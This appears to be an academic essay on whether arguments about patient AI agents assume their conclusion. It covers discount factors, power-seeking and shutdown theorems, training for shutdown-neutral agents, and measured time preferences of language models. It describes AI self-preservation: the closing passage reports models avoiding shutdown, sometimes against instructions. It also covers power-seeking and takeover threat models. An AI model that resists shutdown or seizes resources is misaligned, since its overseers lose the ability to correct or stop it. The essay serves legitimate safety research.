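Thorstad objects that the loss has no upper limit. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 1,000, a neutral agent still chooses each half the time and averages about 500. He compares its reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be better off for not having paid, whether or not they go to jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone won't pay $10 to protect a parked car because they will be $10 better off whether or not the windshield gets smashed. That reasoning goes wrong because the person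 would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one. A neutral agent has no such preference between lengths. So the agent is consistent, but its users may still want the 1,000 coins.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With two standard training algorithms, the neural networks scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than networks trained on an ordinary reward. The researchers then gave the language models a new kind of problem, in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

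| Measure | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

If the models always took their most probable option, they would almost never pay to influence shutdown. If they chose at random according to these probabilities, Qwen would pay about 30% of the time and Llama 23%, whereas a fully neutral agent would never pay.

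## Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The researchers who trained neutral agents on a small grid chose how patient those agents would be by setting the discount factor γ to 0.95. Anyone who builds a formal argument about patient agents makes a similar choice. If an author assumes that an agent weighs all times equally, and then proves that it will accept any finite loss for a lasting gain, a sceptic may suspect that the result comes entirely from that assumption.

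### Valid, circular and question-begging arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, all metals conduct electricity and tin is a metal, so tin conducts electricity. Guaranteeing the conclusion in this way is not a fault, since every valid argument does it. We can have good reasons to believe both premises without testing tin. The conclusion also doesn't imply the premises, since tin could conduct electricity even if some other metal did not.

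An argument begs the question when its premise gives no independent reason to believe the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the logician Richard Whately, in which the premise repeats the conclusion in different words: unlimited free speech must benefit the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone may speak without limit.

In another version, the arguer treats an open question as settled. If everyone agrees that murder is wrong but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder, someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder has assumed an answer to the disputed question. Both arguments are valid, so the encyclopedia classes the fault as epistemic, meaning it concerns our reasons for belief and not the logic. It uses "circular reasoning" for versions with more than one inference,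 such as believing the Bible because it is the word of God and believing in God because the Bible says he exists.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument circular. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) discusses an equivalence type, in which the conclusion is equivalent to a premise, and a dependency type, in which a premise is acceptable only if the conclusion is. Wilson recognises only the first, while the commentary defends recognising the second. In *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, McKeon (2015) calls an argument's premises circular if the ones that the person it is meant to help would have to accept, directly or indirectly, include the conclusion, so the same argument can fail for one person and be useful to another.

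We can determine mathematically whether the long-run argument's premises are equivalent to its conclusion. But whether anyone has reason to accept those premises without already accepting the conclusion depends on what we know about agents.

### Any finite cost means infinite weight

Suppose an agent gives each date t a fixed positive weight wₜ. It compares two streams of utility by keeping a running total of the weighted differences between them, and it accepts a trade if that total eventually becomes positive and stays positive. Such an agent accepts every finite loss for every lasting gain exactly when the sum of its weights, w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + ..., is infinite.

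Suppose first that the sum is infinite. A finite cost falls on finitely many steps, so its weighted size is some finite number L. A lasting gain is at least some positive amount g at every step from some step N on. By a later step T, the running total is at least

g(w_N + ... + w_T) − L

The weights from step N onward still have an infinite sum, because only finitely many come before it. This total therefore eventually passes zero and keeps growing, so the agent accepts the trade.

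If the weights add up to a finite number W, a gain of 1 at every step after step 0 adds W − w₀ to the total, and a loss of C at step 0 subtracts w₀C. The agent refuses the trade whenever C is greater than (W − w₀)/w₀, so some finite losses are too large for it to accept.

The second half of the proof needs only one example of a lasting gain. If an agent would accept any finite loss in exchange for 1 more unit per step, its total weight is infinite, so it would also accept any finite loss for every other lasting gain.

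| Weight of step t | Total weight | Most the agent would pay at step 0 for 1 more at every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | no limit |
| 1 at step 0, one millionth at every later step | infinite | no limit |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | no limit |
| 1/(t + 1)^1.01 | about 100.6 | about 99.6 |
| 0.99ᵗ | 100 | 99 |

Equal weights are therefore sufficient but not necessary for the conclusion. An agent with weights of 1/(t + 1) discounts the future, since its weights fall towards zero and step 99 counts a hundredth as much as the present. It will still give up 100 units now for 1 more at every later step, although its running total only becomes positive after about 4 × 10⁴³ steps.

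If the discount factor γ must be the same at every step, as in most of the literature, and is at most 1, then saying that an agent doesn't discount is equivalent to saying that it will accept any finite loss in exchange for any lasting gain. This is because the weights 1, γ, γ², ... have a finite total when γ is below 1 and an infinite total when γ = 1.

### When a restatement is still informative

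For additive agents with fixed weights, the strong conclusion restates the premise that the total weight is infinite. But we can have different evidence for equivalent statements. For example, a triangle has two equal sides exactly when it has two equal angles, so someone who has measured only the angles and found two equal can conclude that two sides are equal.

Someone might accept equal weights because a toothache next year will hurt as much as one today, before thinking about any trade between present and future utility. They can then learn from the long-run argument what they have committed themselves to. Arrow followed the same reasoning, found the conclusion unacceptable and gave up equal weights. The argument can't help someone whose view of equal weights rests entirely on their view of such trades. Critics of Koopmans similarly object that his continuity axiom already contains the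 impatience he derives from it.

The equivalence also assumes additivity. An agent that judges a stream by its worst step can treat all times alike and still refuse such trades, so a critic who calls the whole argument empty overlooks what additivity contributes.

### A threshold for each trade

Theorems about patient agents usually support the weaker claim that, for any particular finite cost and lasting gain, there is a threshold for γ, below 1, above which the agent accepts the trade.

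Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit at each of the first 100 steps to gain 0.01 at every step after that. The cost is worth (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) and the gain is worth 0.01γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ). The agent accepts if

0.01γ¹⁰⁰ > 1 − γ¹⁰⁰, or γ¹⁰⁰ > 1/1.01

This requires γ above about 0.9999005, or an effective horizon of about 10,050 steps. Without discounting, the agent recovers its losses at step 10,099. If the losses last for 1,000 steps instead of 100, the effective horizon must be about ten times as long.

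The strong claim needs a single discount factor that is high enough for every trade, and only γ = 1 is. An author who proves the weak claim and then writes as if "sufficiently patient" agents accept all such trades is assuming the strong claim without proving it.

The threshold version doesn't assume its conclusion, because we can learn an agent's discount factor from one choice and use it to predict another. Suppose an agent chooses 100 units now over 101 at the next step. Its γ must be below 100/101, or about 0.9901, so we can predict that it will refuse the hundred-step trade.

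We can't confirm the strong claim by observing which trades an agent accepts. Each accepted trade has a threshold below 1, so however many we observe, a γ slightly above the highest threshold, but still below 1, would explain them all. But a single refusal would refute the claim, as long as the agent is additive and believed that the gain would last.

### Indifference by definition

The conclusion follows even more directly with the average criterion. A one-off loss of any finite size has no effect on the long-run average, whatever the agent's goals and surroundings, so anyone who assumes this criterion has already assumed that finite losses don't count.

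Turner and colleagues write γ = 1 for this criterion and observe that optimal policies then ignore "transient reward", the reward an agent gets before it settles into its long-run pattern. An agent that uses the overtaking criterion also doesn't discount, but it does care about transient reward. The notation obscures this difference because it suggests only that the agent doesn't discount.

Their result about shutdown doesn't follow from the definition alone, however. Under the definition, the route to a long-run pattern doesn't count, but the theorem also depends on how many such patterns the agent can reach. They illustrate this with a position in Pac-Man where the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including rewards unrelated to the game's usual score. They also warn against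 reading too much into the theorem. It implies that a robot tends not to stay in any given spot forever, but the robot may still pass through that spot. The robot avoids shutdown altogether only because it can't leave that state once it has entered.

Turner and colleagues answer a different objection, that their claim is empty because optimal policies seek power by definition. They give a counterexample in which a detour gives an agent more power but suits few goals. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals favour it. This rebuts the objection, but it doesn't address whether an agent should ignore what it gives up to reach a better place.

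*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a theorem about average reward doesn't directly cover Blackwell-optimal policies, and so doesn't apply to discount factors close to 1. It partly addresses this by proving that the two criteria give the same probabilities for almost all reward functions. The exceptions involve ties between long-run patterns. These ties are common for simple goals that assign a reward of 1 to some states and 0 to the rest.

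### A claim about endless horizons

An online discussion from 2010 shows how the patience premise can enter an argument unnoticed. One participant claimed that if agents' planning horizons are long enough, or infinite, they all converge on maximising their computing power and using it to simulate and predict the universe. Another said the idea applies to agents that are serious about their long-term goals, and that such agents would first take control of large amounts of space and resources, partly to avoid fates such as being eaten by aliens.

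The second participant added that discounting would avoid this behaviour but would make the long-term goal less likely to be achieved. In a related exchange, someone said that agents can have any utility function they like, with or without discounting, and don't have to justify it.

The original claim is ambiguous about what a long horizon is. An agent with γ = 0.99 can plan over an endless future, but its effective horizon is only 100 steps. The claim holds only if the agent gives the far future a lot of weight, and describing the agent as "serious about long-term goals" assumes this without stating it. The convergence follows trivially if being serious means accepting any finite delay for a lasting improvement, but it doesn't follow if being serious only means caring to some extent about later times.

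"Summing utility over an endless future" concedes this point in its remark about discounting. But an agent that discounts wouldn't regard its behaviour as the loss described, because it values what it gives up less than what it gets now. If agents can have any utility function, the claim covers only those that happen to be patient enough.

The argument still supports a useful claim about how large the benefit must be for an agent to gather resources first. Suppose an agent can either get 1 unit of utility at every step, or get nothing for k steps while it gathers resources and then m units at every step after that. It will gather resources if mγᵏ > 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, it will gather for up to 68 steps to double its later utility, and for up to 1,374 steps to multiply it by a million. Even a fairly impatient agent will gather resources first if it can do so quickly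 and the benefit is large.

The strong version is also harder to defend when the drawbacks are lasting. In his work on power-seeking, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help agents with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

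An infinite total weight is enough to connect these claims only if the competing concern is a finite loss of utility. Suppose an agent cares about people at every step, and taking power gains it 1 unit of utility per step but harms people in a way that reduces its utility by 2 units per step. It then loses 1 unit per step forever, so the more patient it is, the more reason it has to decline.

Thorstad identifies a still stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He objects that a theorem about resisting shutdown supports a different premise. The theorem might explain why people couldn't easily stop an agent already pursuing such a goal, but it doesn't show that agents will have one.

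### What survives at a fixed discount factor

Fixing γ at 0.99 shows how much each result depends on perfect or nearly perfect patience. The numbers come from the earlier examples for each result.

| Result | Holds at γ = 0.99? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An agent accepts any finite cost for any lasting gain | no | it pays at most 99 for 1 more per step |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | yes | defecting against a cooperator must give at most 201 |
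| Players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level | not in general | depends on the game and the payoffs |
| Keeping more options open is optimal for most arrangements of the rewards | yes | the plans must match step by step |
| An action that leads to more final states is more likely to be optimal | not in general | in the eleven-state grid, avoiding shutdown must take at most 59 unpaid steps |
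| Agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown | doesn't apply | the result is about a different criterion |
| An agent with a preference about its shutdown button will try to influence it (Thornley's First Theorem) | yes | the agent must not mind tampering |
| An agent will make sacrifices to influence shutdown (Thornley's Third Theorem) | yes | at 1 unit per step, it pays at most 0.99 for a 0.01 better chance of continuing |

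The objection that the argument assumes its conclusion is strongest against the first result. Several of the other results hold at γ = 0.99 or lower, and greater patience mainly leads an agent to accept a larger sacrifice or a longer detour.

Turner and colleagues concede that their power-seeking theorems for all discount factors, which don't assume a patient agent, require symmetries that are hard to satisfy. Their theorems about average reward apply to many more environments, because average reward doesn't depend on what happens on the way to a final state. Turner and colleagues thus gain generality by assuming a criterion under which a detour doesn't lower the agent's score.

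Thornley's First Theorem makes no assumption about patience. In his work on the shutdown problem, Thorstad lists six assumptions, including that the agent plans by working backwards from what it would choose at the next step. Patience can still affect which outcome the agent prefers. If the agent would lose 5 units of utility at the next step by continuing and then gain 1 unit at every later step, it prefers to continue only if its discount factor γ is above 5/6. A less patient agent would rather shut down, and the theorem then implies that it will try to get people to press the shutdown button.

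### Reasons and designers

Applying these results requires a reason to think that agents will be patient, independent of the behaviour being predicted. The most general reason would be that rationality requires patience. However, consistency over time does not determine γ, and only those who accept a strong form of temporal neutrality have grounds for γ = 1. Even then, the requirement concerns how agents ought to weigh times, and actual agents may not meet it.

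Designers can choose patient agents because patience makes them more useful. If a reward comes 1,000 steps after the work that earns it, the discount factor γ must be at least about 0.9993 for the reward to keep half its value. Longer tasks justify a higher γ. But useful tasks end, so they never justify an infinite total weight.

A participant in the 2010 exchange gave designers another reason. Much ordinary discounting stands in for danger and for the difficulty of predicting or controlling the future. The participant argued that designers should leave these risks out of the utility function and let the agent estimate them, since they change over time. Little discounting would remain for a machine that doesn't age and rarely breaks down. This is good advice about modelling, and it could produce agents with almost no pure time preference, though they would still give less weight to steps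 they might not reach.

The trained agent may also end up with a different discount factor from the one used in training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. If training can produce a goal that the designers didn't intend, it can presumably also make the agent more or less patient than they intended.

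### Selection among agents

Competition might favour patient agents even if nobody designs them. Suppose two agents start with the same wealth and earn the same constant return on their savings. Suppose also that each doubling of what an agent spends in a step adds the same amount of utility. Each agent then does best by saving a share γ of its wealth at every step. After 1,000 steps, an agent with γ = 0.999 has about 8,500 times as much wealth as one with γ = 0.99. The agents with the most resources will therefore mostly be patient.

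This reason is independent of the long-run argument because it depends on how wealth grows, not on what anyone thinks an agent ought to do. It applies only if agents can keep what they save and the more patient one survives long enough to benefit. It also gives no reason to expect γ to be exactly 1, because selection favours the most patient of the agents that exist, whatever its discount factor is. Under the same savings rule, an agent with γ = 1 would save everything at every step, so it would become the richest agent but never spend any of its wealth.

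Selection by developers works differently. If developers keep the agents that do best on tests lasting a few hours, they select only for patience over those hours, because an agent that ignores everything after the test can do as well as one that cares about the next million years.

### Measured preferences of language models

Language models are the artificial agents whose time preferences researchers have tried to measure most directly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the standard method, which it borrows from research on people. A model must choose between two rewards of different sizes and delays. Researchers assume that it picks the one with the higher value of

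λ(t) × r

where r is the reward, t is the delay and λ(t) is the weight for that delay. They then look for the function λ that best fits the choices. The work cautions that functions developed for people may not suit artificial agents, and that researchers also need to check whether the fitted function stays the same in different contexts.

*EconEvals* (2025) applies the method to a range of language models. The prompt asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a different sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers find the annual interest rate that best fits each model's choices and score how reliably the model follows it. As a check, they also specify an interest rate in the prompt. At 5%, compounded continuously, a model should treat $100 now as equivalent to about $105.13 in a year or $128.40 in five years. The check helps separate a model's preferences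 from mistakes in arithmetic.

We can't infer a model's pure time preference from the results, because the choices are about money, which can earn interest. The money is also the user's, and a model can give good financial advice without having the preferences that its advice implies.

A discount function may not describe a model's choices at all. *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) reports a test with later rewards of roughly $25, $55 and $85. A model that discounts should become more likely to wait as the extra reward grows relative to the extra delay. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, showed no such regular pattern, and steering several models towards sadness didn't reliably restore it. If a model's choices don't fit any discount function, we can't say that its γ is high or low.

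Choices that fit a discount function may reflect imitation. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user asks a model to explain its choices between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier sum that falls from 20 cents to 13. According to the reply, the model has no preferences or use for money, and its answers came from an estimate of how people usually choose. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of how it produced that output, but this explanation is plausible for a system trained on human writing. If it is correct, the measured impatience is a fact about people.

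Even perfectly regular choices over five years wouldn't show that the total weight is infinite. If each step is a month, the weights 1/(t + 1) and 1/(t + 1)^1.01 differ by about 4% after five years, but only the first has an infinite total. Any finite list of measured weights is consistent with both a finite and an infinite total, so experiments of this kind can support the threshold version but not the strong one.

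Tests of shutdown resistance don't measure long-run patience. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by researchers at Google DeepMind, the resistance disappeared in three models once the instructions explained how to comply. The models had been told to finish a short list of problems, so an agent that cared only about the next few steps would have the same reason to continue.
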